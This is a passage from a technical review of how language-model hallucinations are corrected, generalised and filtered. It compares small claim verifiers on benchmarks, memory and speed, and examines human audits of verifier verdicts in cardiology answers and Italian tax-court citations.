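*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) gives the rewriting model more evidence. The system builds a graph of which passages support or contradict which claims and uses it to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The rewriting model then receives the false claims, every passage connected to them, and an instruction to remove claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The system repeats this process as long as the measured precision rises.

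They tested it on everyday explanations, half written by Reddit users and half by Mixtral 8x22B, a large model. When four large models did the rewriting, average precision rose by 21 points. However, the model that rewrote the text also scored it. People who checked 30 answers found that the system had corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. An average answer had 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so rewriting fixed about 1.6 errors and lost at least 1.2 correct claims per answer. The figures don't show how many of the lost claims became errors and how many disappeared.

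Another test used 100 single claims, each with some evidence for it and some against. All were true, so a perfect corrector would have left them unchanged. A separate model judged the output equivalent to the original in 87 cases when Mixtral 8x22B did the rewriting, 78 with IBM's Granite 4.0 Small and 60 with Llama 3.3 70B.

Correction is riskiest when the draft is already accurate. Llama 3.3 70B's answers to history questions typically had precision above 89%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' system changed that precision very little, and most rival methods lowered it. Precision fell most when gpt-oss-120b corrected the answers without retrieved evidence. Corrections can also cause a substantial share of the errors that remain. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), they introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors in the final answers.

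### From a date to a decade

Generalising a claim correctly avoids the risk of turning a true claim into a false one, since anyone born on 3 May 1931 was also born in the 1930s. It can also make a false claim true without the system knowing the right date. If the person was actually born in 1934, replacing "3 May 1931" with "the 1930s" corrects the error. However, the generalised claim is less informative.

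*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (February 2026) calls its version selective abstraction. The same model writes the answer, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below the user's threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Poland", then "Marie Curie was born in Europe", and the last option is to delete the claim. The model rates each version, picks the most specific one above the threshold, and writes the chosen claims up as prose. The researchers checked 582 of these steps by hand and found that in 96.2% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

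A count of claims would hide that loss, so the study measures the information in a claim c by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

I(c) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. These counts give "born in London" an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" a score of 0.28, so the vaguer claim keeps about 70% of the information. In this study, coverage is the share of the original answer's information that remains, and risk is the share of remaining claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. The model gpt-oss-120b checked claims against Wikipedia, and its judgements agreed well with human labels on 500 claims.

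Five models each wrote, rated and generalised their own text. Qwen3-4B is the only small language model among them. The table compares generalising against redaction, which deletes claims below the threshold, by the area under the risk–coverage curve (multiplied by 100, lower is better).

| Model | Biographies: redaction | Generalising | Improvement | LongFact: redaction | Generalising | Improvement |
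|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 36% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 11% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26% | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 17% | 32.4 | 27.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14% | 15.8 | 14.0 | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 10% |

Generalising performed best in all ten comparisons, and Qwen3-4B gained least on both sets of prompts. Producing a series of vaguer versions may be more complicated than the task requires. The full method outperformed a single revision of each doubtful claim by an average of only 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, and it had no advantage on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b.

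In gpt-oss-20b's original biography of the film director George Cukor, for example, 70% of the claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75 reduced that to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information, and the text now included the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

The method is also slow. On ten biographies, gpt-oss-20b running on a data-centre graphics card took 8.5 seconds to write an answer with little reasoning and about 80 seconds to write and generalise one. At the lowest threshold tested, generalising cut the share of unsupported claims from 92% to 80% and kept 63% of the information. Letting the model reason for longer before answering took 89 seconds and also reached 80%, without removing anything. Only stricter thresholds lowered the share further, and the strictest brought it to 64% while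 keeping 36% of the information.

Whether readers gain depends on how bad the draft was. GPT-5.6 compared 100 generalised answers with the originals, with access to web sources, and most often found the generalised one more useful:

| Writer | Generalised answer preferred | Original preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 12 | 5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 1 | 4 |
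| Qwen3-30B | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 3 | 7 |

GPT-5.2 made few errors to begin with, so generalising its answers mostly removed useful detail. The comparison was with untouched text, so it doesn't show whether readers would prefer generalised answers to ones with the doubtful claims deleted.

### Calibrated generalisation on 11,705 claims

In the April 2026 study *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, the filter keeps each claim as written, replaces it with a single coarser version, or omits it. A verifier scores both versions against the evidence, and each version has its own threshold. The researchers used labelled answers to choose the two thresholds. They considered only pairs for which a cautious statistical estimate put the share of unsupported claims in the output below 10%, and chose the pair with the highest utility. A supported original claim scores 1, a supported coarser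 claim 0.6, an omitted claim 0, and any unsupported claim −1.

GPT-5.4, a large model, wrote the answers to all 2,280 LongFact prompts. In the table, "support precision" is the study's term for factual precision. "Specificity retained" counts each original claim as 1 and each coarser claim as 0.6, whether or not the claim has support.

| Treatment | Claims left | Support precision | Specificity retained | Utility |
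|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 11,705 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.846 |
| Abstain on whole answers | 7,365 | 0.983 | 0.629 | 0.607 |
| Drop failed claims | 10,823 | 0.988 | 0.925 | 0.902 |
| Calibrated generalisation | 11,085 | 0.987 | 0.938 | 0.913 |
| Generalisation with a perfect verifier | 11,056 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Abstaining on whole answers lost the most detail and was less precise than dropping single claims. By this measure of utility, it was worse than not filtering at all.

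The difference between deleting and generalising is much smaller. Judging by the totals, the calibrated filter generalised only about 260 claims, or 2% of the text, and around 95% of those had support. It kept almost exactly as many claims in their original wording as the filter that only deletes. The weight of 0.6 for a coarser claim is an assumption, but so few of the 260 claims were unsupported that generalising would still do better than deleting at much lower weights.

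The last row shows that even a perfect verifier could rescue only about 250 of GPT-5.4's roughly 900 unsupported claims (28%) by switching to the coarser version. For the rest, the coarser version was also unsupported. A longer series of increasingly vague versions would presumably rescue more claims, but those claims would be less informative.

### When a small model writes the draft and the repair

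GPT-5.4's text was 92% supported before editing. A small model whose claims are 40% true would have 60 false claims in every 100 instead of 8, so it has far more to gain from repair but would also have to write far more repairs.

If the verifier also checks each rewrite, and judges rewrites as well as it judged the draft's claims, then filtering multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the same factor in both cases, the s/f from the filtering formulas. Rewriting therefore gives higher precision than deletion only if the rewrites, before this second check, are true more often than the draft's claims were before the first.

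The table shows this for 100 generated claims, 40 of which are true. The verifier again passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so it sends 52 back.

| Treatment of the 52 failed claims | Claims left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 48 | 75% |
| Rewrite, half of the rewrites true, check again | 77 | 78% |
| Rewrite, a fifth of the rewrites true, check again | 66 | 69% |
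| Rewrite, half of the rewrites true, no second check | 100 | 62% |

Rewriting the failed claims from memory would probably fall short of the 40% bar, because they are mostly claims that the model got wrong the first time. The prospects are better when the model can see the source. Qwen2.5-7B had the source in the RAGTruth experiment, and accuracy per claim was about the same after its repairs as after deletion. But its rewrites had to pass a verifier more than four times its size, and many of the claims it received had nothing wrong with them.

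Small models don't generalise claims well without training. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B to make claims less specific until they reached a given level of confidence. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whether or not it was unsure of them. To build better training examples, they had the model answer each question 100 times, and GPT-4o wrote a statement broad enough to cover a chosen share of the answers. For example, if the answers to a question about the date of Brexit included 2020, 2019 and 2016, the statement might cover the first two or all three.

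After training on 3,770 such examples, the 8B model followed the requested confidence more closely, even on biographies, which were not in its training data. At a moderate confidence level, it reduced the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to the year alone, which is a sound generalisation. But at a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which doesn't follow from the original claim and couldn't be confirmed in an encyclopedia.

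Training a small model to correct errors has also partly succeeded. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter Granite model on corrections from their full system. On the same kind of questions, it improved precision whichever large model did the scoring, but always by less than the full system did. Its gains were smaller on other kinds of text. It needs only one model call per correction, which matters on a consumer machine.

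Generalisation also depends on errors being close to the truth. If a model gets the year of a medal wrong by three, giving only the decade may make the claim true, but if it invented the medal, even "won an award" may be false. The 28% figure for GPT-5.4 has no counterpart for small models, whose errors could be further from the truth. That could explain Qwen3-4B's relatively small gains from selective abstraction, but so could poor confidence ratings or badly written generalisations.

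Weaker models also seem to build more on their own mistakes. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) gave three models the same 200 factual questions and counted the answers that stated a wrong fact and then added claims that depended on it. The smallest model, ALLaM-2-7B, gave 72 such answers, compared with 21 for Qwen3.6-27B and 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Correcting only the first wrong fact in such an answer leaves later claims that contradict the correction. Generalising can also leave later errors in place. If a biography gives the wrong university and then describes the man's years there, changing the name to "a university" makes that sentence true but doesn't fix the false description.

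Weaker drafts contain fewer correct claims for a rewrite to spoil. This helps only if the model doing the rewrite has much better information than the model that wrote the draft, either because it is larger or because it is given good evidence. When neither is available, dates are the easiest details to generalise, because an ordinary program can replace a full date with its year or decade without using a model.

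## Verifiers small enough to run beside a small model

In most experiments so far, the model that judged the claims was much larger than a small language model and often ran on a company's servers. People tend to run a small model locally to keep their documents private or to avoid paying for each request, and sending every claim to a hosted verifier gives up both advantages. Verifiers of about 0.4 to 8 billion parameters can run on the same machine as the small model. Most of them only decide whether a supplied document supports a claim.

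### HallDetect

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (August 2026) describes HallDetect, a detector that fits on one consumer graphics card. A language model first copies the claims out of an answer word for word, using the extraction prompt described earlier. The experiments used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B (slightly over the small-model limit), all compressed to about 4 bits per parameter.

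A much smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large (435 million parameters), then compares each claim with the source. It was trained on entailment. Given a passage and a statement, it estimates the probability that the passage supports the statement (E), contradicts it (C) or does neither. It computes all three probabilities in one pass, without generating text.

In a long passage, the one sentence that matters can have little effect on the result. HallDetect therefore divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 overlapping pieces. It checks the claim against every piece and keeps the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction, which may come from different pieces:

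score(c) = max P(E) − max P(C)

The paper uses a news report about a city's transit plan as an example. A summary of the report states that the mayor opposed the plan, when the mayor had spoken in favour of it. This claim has a support score of 0.18 and a contradiction score of 0.86, so it scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The summary also mentions underground parking, which appears nowhere in the report, and that claim scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15.

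The score for a whole answer with n claims is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores:

H = 1 − (score(c₁) × … × score(cₙ))^(1/n)

HallDetect flags the answer if H is at least 0.5, and it sets H to 1 if any claim scores zero or less. The paper presents the second rule as flagging an answer for one confident contradiction, but the parking claim would be enough to flag the summary even though its probability of contradiction was only 0.21.

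HallDetect can also pass an answer that contains an unsupported claim. Suppose the biography of Anton Verbeek had the right year for his medal, so that six claims score 0.9 each, while the claim about the family of bakers scores 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. H is then 0.45 and the answer passes. With two other claims instead of six, H would be 0.71 and HallDetect would flag the answer. A filter could avoid this by applying a cut-off to each claim separately. However, the benchmarks only have labels for whole answers, so the experiments don't measure how accurate the verdicts on individual claims are.

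The table gives the range of results across the three extraction models. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that HallDetect flags.

| Benchmark | Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | News summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 |
| FalseSum | Summaries with planted errors | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 |
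| PubMedQA | Biomedical answers | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 |
| TofuEval | Dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 |

HallDetect misses few hallucinated answers but raises many false alarms. On TofuEval, nearly four out of five flagged summaries were faithful to the source.

HallDetect did better than the other low-cost methods on every benchmark except PubMedQA, though not always by much. On news summaries with Mistral 7B, its F1 was 0.76, compared with 0.73 for a method that writes five new summaries and measures how much the original differs from them. Asking the compressed models to reason about the summary and give a verdict worked much worse, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemma and 0.32 for Llama. The paper suggests that compression harms this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't test the uncompressed models, so the cause could be something else. The paper also describes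 HallDetect as stable across extraction models, which is true for news summaries but not for PubMedQA.

No ablation isolates what makes HallDetect work. In the closest comparison, DeBERTa received the whole article and summary at once and reached a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.52 on news. HallDetect's recall is nearly twice as high, but it splits both the summary and the article, so the gain could come from either change. DeBERTa's input limit may also have cut off the ends of long articles. All results come from single runs. The paper names a comparison with MiniCheck, HallDetect's closest competitor, as the most important next experiment.

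### What a balanced accuracy of 78% means

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) introduced a family of small verifiers and LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used to test most later verifiers. LLM-AggreFact originally combined ten datasets and later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each item consists of a document, a claim and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. Most of the claims come from language models' summaries and answers to questions.

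Just over three quarters of the claims are supported, so a verifier that passed everything would be right more than 75% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. If s is again the share of supported claims that pass and f the share of unsupported claims that pass,

balanced accuracy = (s + 1 − f) / 2

A verifier that passes every claim, or guesses at random, has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Rearranging the definition of balanced accuracy gives s − f = 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1, and s − f is the term in the gain formula that measures how well the verifier separates true claims from false ones. A balanced accuracy of 78% means s − f is 0.56. The earlier worked examples, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, assumed a balanced accuracy of 85%, which is higher than the benchmark average of any verifier discussed here.

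Balanced accuracy doesn't determine s and f separately. The table shows three verifiers that all score 78%, each filtering 100 claims of which 40 are true:

| s | f | False removals | False passes | Claims kept | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.34 | 4 | 20 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 9 | 13 | 44% | 70% |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 14 | 6 | 32% | 81% |

If 70 of the 100 claims were true, precision after filtering would range from 86% to 94%, and the number of true claims wrongly removed would range from 7 to 24. Anyone choosing a verifier for a filter therefore needs to know how often it accepts false claims and how often it rejects true ones, but most papers don't report both rates.

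Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, do give the counts for their 4-billion-parameter verifier on RAGTruth:

| | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 13,649 | 1,396 |
| Unsupported claims | 282 | 984 |

The verifier's balanced accuracy here is 84%. Used as a filter, it would raise precision from 92% to 98% and keep 85% of the claims, but 59% of the claims it removed would be supported. That share is high mostly because the text was already accurate. With the same error rates and a generator that makes true claims 40% of the time, only 7% of the removed claims would be supported, and precision would rise from 40% to 73%.

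Averages over the benchmark also hide large differences between datasets. In Bergeron and colleagues' comparison, no model reached 61% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. Most of the better models scored between 84% and 90% on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning. A score of 60% means that s − f is only 0.2. If such a verifier passed 90% of true claims, it would also pass 70% of false ones, and filtering a text in which 40% of the claims were true would raise that share only to 46%.

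### Compact verifiers compared

Checking a claim often requires combining facts from several sentences. To teach a small model to do this, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences that support a fact only when read together, and then write a document containing those pairs. Leaving out one sentence of a pair produced a similar document that no longer supports the claim. They trained the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 on 14,000 examples made by this method and a related one, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. It scored 74.7% on the original ten datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4.

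Bespoke Labs later made a 7-billion-parameter version. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the model's training data came from Llama 3.1 405B through a proprietary selection process.

Bergeron and colleagues started from 86,024 web documents. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote them in different styles and wrote one supported or unsupported claim for each. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B both judged the claims and explained their verdicts. After removing unreliable examples, the researchers used the remaining 75,360 to train Qwen3-4B to prefer Qwen3-32B's responses. The training raised Qwen3-4B's balanced accuracy from 73.8% to 75.7%.

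A better prompt may achieve about as much without any training. *Teaching Language Models to Check Grounded Claim Factuality with Human Test-Taking Strategies* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) adapts advice for students taking reading tests. The model splits the claim into facts, and for each one checks whether the document mentions the subject and object, supports their descriptions, and states the relation between them. It then checks whether anything still unverified can be inferred. For example, if a document states that ice can turn into water and water into vapour, and vice versa, this last step allows the model to infer that vapour can become ice, which the document never states.

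With this prompt, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored 75.6%. It was a later release than the one HalluGuard was built on, so the near-identical scores don't prove that HalluGuard's training was unnecessary. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B to imitate a 30-billion-parameter model, one to split claims and the other to check facts. Imitation raised the score from 56.3% to 71.3%, and further training on the small model's own mistakes raised it to 73.6%.

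In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 1B to write brief reasoning before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reasoning for examples from LLM-AggreFact's development set. They discarded the examples where GPT-4o-mini's verdict disagreed with the human label, a fifth of the total, without investigating which was wrong.

| Verifier | Parameters | Training for this task | Balanced accuracy |
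|---|---|---|---|
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 24,100 benchmark development examples with added reasoning | 78.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | Synthetic data from Llama 3.1 405B | 77.4% |
| HalluGuard | 4 billion | 75,360 synthetic examples | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B with test-taking prompt | 4 billion | None | 75.6% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 0.77 billion | 35,000 synthetic and entailment examples | 75.0% |
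| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on test-taking | 0.6 billion, twice | Examples from two benchmarks' development sets, with a larger model's reasoning | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 8 billion | None | 70.3% |

GPT-4o scored 75.9% on the same eleven datasets. Model size explains little of the ranking, since FactCG, a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 75.6% in Ye and colleagues' comparison.

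ThinknCheck's first place is less impressive than it looks because its training examples came from the same datasets as the test. When Ye and colleagues left out the training examples derived from LLM-AggreFact, their 0.6B model's score after imitation training fell from 71.3% to 62.1%. ThinknCheck's 0.7-point lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck could easily disappear or reverse on new material.

Rao and colleagues also tested on scientific claims from SciFact, where ThinknCheck scored 64.7% and Bespoke-MiniCheck 50.0%, no better than chance. A version of ThinknCheck trained to answer without reasoning scored 21.7%. Reversing its answers would give 78.3%, so the low score probably reflects something other than weak judgement, such as a fault in its output format. Format affects other low scores too. Qwen3-0.6B scored 35.0% in Bergeron and colleagues' test, which counted any badly formatted answer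 as wrong, but 56.3% in Ye and colleagues'.

ThinknCheck's score on LLM-AggreFact fell to 57.5% with the reasoning step removed, and HalluGuard's fell to 67.6% with reasoning turned off. Small generative models seem to need this step, but the MiniCheck and FactCG classifiers score about 75% without it. ThinknCheck was most accurate when it wrote a medium amount of reasoning. It tended to pass claims that merely reused the document's phrases when it wrote very little, and to reject supported claims when it wrote a lot. Harder claims probably prompt longer reasoning, so forcing the model to write less might not help.

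Most of these models fail at checking claims that require arithmetic. If a document gives Verbeek's year of birth and the year of his medal, checking a claim about his age when he won it requires subtraction. On school mathematics problems rewritten as claims, ThinknCheck was right 52.2% of the time and Bespoke-MiniCheck 51.3%; guessing would give 50%. Adding about 1,000 scientific and arithmetic examples to ThinknCheck's training raised its accuracy to 61.0%.

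A classifier like MiniCheck gives each claim a score, so a user can adjust the filter's threshold by hand or set it by conformal calibration. ThinknCheck, HalluGuard and the test-taking models answer only yes or no. Ye and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has to tune a threshold for each dataset, but it fixes the filter at one trade-off between precision and retention.

### Memory and time

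HallDetect's verifier takes up less than 1 gigabyte of graphics memory. The model that extracts claims reads the answer but not the source document. The model that wrote the answer could probably extract the claims too, which would leave the verifier as the only extra model to load. ThinknCheck is similarly small. Its billion parameters, at 4 bits each, take up about half a gigabyte, plus the memory it needs while running.

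Time is the bigger problem, because one answer requires many checks. Tang and colleagues calculate that a biography of 110 to 150 words requires 130 to 205 checks, since it contains 26 to 41 facts and FActScore compares each with five passages. Their Flan-T5 model cost $0.24 to run for 13,000 checks, compared with $107 for GPT-4. At $0.80 per hour of graphics-card time, $0.24 covers 18 minutes, which is about 83 milliseconds per check, or 11 to 17 seconds per biography. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives about 200 milliseconds per check for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the same checks would take 26 to 41 seconds if run one after another. Running several at once would be faster, but a consumer graphics card may be slower than the hardware used for these figures.

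The HallDetect paper doesn't report how long its passes take. With ten claims, the most its prompt allows, HallDetect needs up to 310 passes. At the speed of Tang and colleagues' DeBERTa model, roughly 70 milliseconds per check, those passes would take about 21 seconds. That estimate may be too high, because most of HallDetect's pieces are much shorter than a full document.

Verifiers that write out their reasoning generate text for every claim. With the test-taking prompt, Qwen3-4B used about 2,100 tokens on average on LLM-AggreFact. The version that reasons at length before answering used about 17,000 and was less accurate, at 73.1%.

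Checking whole sentences without splitting them into facts would save time. Tang and colleagues found that splitting each sentence into its two to four facts multiplied the computation by about as much without consistently improving accuracy. For Qwen3-4B with the test-taking prompt, splitting added one point. But the verifiers in these tests only had to judge whole sentences. A filter has to know which fact failed if it is to delete only that fact, such as "in 1964" in a sentence about a bridge. One compromise would be to check whole sentences first and split only those that fail, though this could miss an error inside a sentence that passes.

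### RH-RAG, a complete local pipeline

*RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) combines these parts in a system that writes long reports from confidential documents without sending anything to an outside service. It runs on two NVIDIA T4 graphics cards with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Singh calls this consumer-grade hardware, although T4s are made for data centres. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5-7B plans, writes and revises the reports.

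The planner makes an outline from summaries of the source documents and gives each section its own search terms. The writer then produces one section at a time from the five best-matching passages and short summaries of the previous section and the report so far. Before accepting a section, the checker sets aside sentences that only provide style or transitions, and Mistral 7B splits the rest into claims. The checker retrieves five passages for each claim, and a DeBERTa-v3-large model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.

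The system accepts the section if at least 80% of its claims are supported. Otherwise, it turns the failed claims into new searches and has the model correct, weaken or remove only the sentences that contain them. It then checks the section again, for up to three rounds. The 80% threshold is much looser than HallDetect's standard. A section with 20 claims can pass with four unsupported or even contradicted, whereas HallDetect would flag it for one such claim.

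The verifier's mistakes limit how high the threshold can usefully be. By the earlier claim retention formula, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a section needs to be about 86% true to reach the 80% threshold on average. With s = 0.78 and f = 0.22, even an error-free section would average 78% and usually go back for revision, which could spoil correct sentences. Singh saw a similar problem at a threshold of 90%. In legal reports, the verifier rejected valid claims whose wording differed from the retrieved passages, and the extra revisions sometimes made the text less fluent without making it more accurate.

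Singh tested the system on 60 books, financial reports and court cases, with 170 requests. Removing the checker and its revisions lowered AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the source, from 76.7 to 73.3 on books, from 78.5 to 74.2 on financial reports and from 78.3 to 73.7 on court cases. A second automatic measure, SummaC, fell by about 6 points on all three types of document.

These gains are weaker evidence than they seem because both measures come from models that do much the same job as the checker, so text revised until it passes one such model is likely to score well on another. Both are also less accurate than the verifiers in the table above. On the original LLM-AggreFact datasets, AlignScore had a balanced accuracy of 70.4%, and the two versions of SummaC had 62.1% and 67.9%. Singh doesn't report human ratings of accuracy, how much text the revisions removed or how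 long a report takes.

Passing the checker also doesn't make a report good. A sample guide to financial independence repeats a few sentences about cash flow in section after section. It also includes the advice that "it is important to have a long memory" of the guide, apparently because the model treated its own memory notes as content.

### When the evidence has to be found first

Every claim in LLM-AggreFact comes with a document, about 560 tokens long on average, and a label that records whether the document supports the claim. Some of the claims come from models answering from memory, but a document had already been found for each of these too. The scores therefore don't measure how a verifier performs when a search returns the wrong page or nothing useful.

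Tang and colleagues also assume that a single document is enough to verify each claim, and their benchmark doesn't test claims whose evidence is spread across several documents. Rewriting claims so that each makes sense on its own changed 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve the verifiers' accuracy. Tang and colleagues still expect the rewriting to matter when a system has to find its own evidence.

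RH-RAG's task falls between these two situations because its checker has to search, but only within the documents the report is supposed to be based on. If a small model writes a biography from memory, the evidence for its claims could be anywhere, or might not exist in any source the filter can reach.

Suppose a search finds the right evidence for 70% of true claims, and the verifier treats the other true claims like false ones, passing 20% of them. If the verifier has s = 0.9 when given the right document, its effective s falls to 0.69, and its balanced accuracy drops from 85% to about 75%. If 40% of the generator's claims are true, the verifier wrongly removes about 12 true claims in every 100 claims, up from 4. A perfect verifier using the same search would no longer pass 12 false claims, but it would still wrongly remove 12 true ones.

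## What audits found when people checked the verifier

To learn how often a verifier is right inside a working system, people have to check its verdicts. Few studies do this, because it is slow. Most assume the verdicts are correct and use them to count errors.

### 606 flagged claims about heart disease

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* describes a system that answered 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer without retrieved passages. The cheaper GPT-4.1-mini then split the answer into claims, compared each claim with five guideline passages and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, in up to three rounds. Both are hosted OpenAI models, so the results don't show how a small model would perform.

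The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines. One searched 525 large pieces of text. The other three used 1,035 smaller pieces and searched all of them, only those from the relevant guideline, or only those from the relevant section of that guideline. The researchers ran each set-up three times with the same models, for 1,920 runs in all.

On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims, and the researchers checked every one by hand:

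| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Another source backs the claim and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Only the first group counts as hallucinations. Their share was lowest with the large pieces (44.7%) and highest when the search covered only the relevant section (50.6%). Even in that best set-up, trusting the verifier would have meant reporting about twice as many hallucinations as there were. That set-up also relied on the researchers' record of which section each question came from, which most systems don't have.

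The result looks worse when each claim is counted only once. The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) were hallucinations. Hallucinations drew more flags on average than correct claims did, so repeated flags are better evidence of a hallucination than a single flag. Claims flagged by all four set-ups were hallucinations 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged by only one.

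The audit may overstate the verifier's errors. A practising doctor reviewed the 62 distinct claims first labelled as hallucinations and reclassified three, but the paper describes no such review of the 235 supposed verifier errors. GPT-5.4, given the same claims and passages, also refuted 113 of those 235. If both models were right about all 113, 66% of the flags would be correct and about a third would still be wrong.

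### The claims the verifier accepted

In the blind part of the audit, the doctor judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found that five were wrong. The sample deliberately included many claims that GPT-5.4 disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

At the audit's error rate, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted would be wrong, more than the 284 it caught. The share of false claims that pass, f, is then 452 / (452 + 284), or 61%, with a confidence interval from 25% to 77%. The share of true claims that pass, s, is about 98%. Leaving aside the unverifiable claims, a filter that deleted every flagged claim would have raised precision only from about 95% to 97%.

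The paper reports a different measure of missed errors. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. But each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so some errors counted as missed may not have been in the answer being checked.

### From 284 errors to 32 answers

After correction, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, compared with 284 hallucinated claims at the start. The paper describes this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but that compares claims with answers. The 32 answers contained 49 genuine errors, so the like-for-like reduction is about sixfold.

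The figure of 49 covers only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. Errors that it accepted from the start are not in the starting or final total. Adding the estimated 452 such errors to both totals gives a drop from about 736 errors to 501, or roughly a third.

This system also rewrote claims that a plain filter would have deleted. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations and weakened another eight into more defensible claims. It also introduced errors into 15 of the 75 distinct true claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. A filter would have deleted all 75 but added nothing false.

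The count probably missed some of the damage. The audit linked 44 flags to harmful corrections, but only 17 of the 49 remaining errors came from correction. The verifier had presumably accepted the other bad rewrites.

### A filter for court citations

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of mistake for a filter that only deletes. They had DeepSeek V3, a large model, summarise Italian tax-court judgments and list the legal sources behind each decision. A program that used no language model then searched the judgment for each citation. It tried the exact wording first, then a standard identifier for the law or ruling, then the document's number with the year close by. A general legal principle had to appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 recognised principles.

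Two tax-law experts checked the 264 citations from 50 judgments:

| | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citation | 226 | 7 |
| Hallucinated citation | 2 | 29 |

The filter removed 36 citations and cut the error rate from 11.7% (31 of 264) to 0.9% (2 of 228). It kept 226 of the 233 correct citations (s = 97.0%) and 2 of the 31 incorrect ones (f = 6.5%). The cardiology verifier passed about the same share of true claims, but roughly nine times the share of false ones.

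The court filter had an easier task, because a program can look up whether a judgment mentions a particular ruling, while deciding whether a reworded claim contradicts a guideline requires interpretation. Its low f also depends heavily on one category. Of the 31 bad citations, 20 were supposed legal principles, and the filter caught them all. The experts who labelled the citations had also written the list of allowed principles, so the filter and the labels were likely to agree. The filter passed 2 of the other 11 bad citations (18%), both of which had a number and year that appeared in the judgment but named the wrong court.

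A citation that passes may still be unhelpful. The experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to the legal question. But a lookup like this needs no second model, so it could easily run beside a small language model wherever claims contain exact references.

### Verdicts on text from small models

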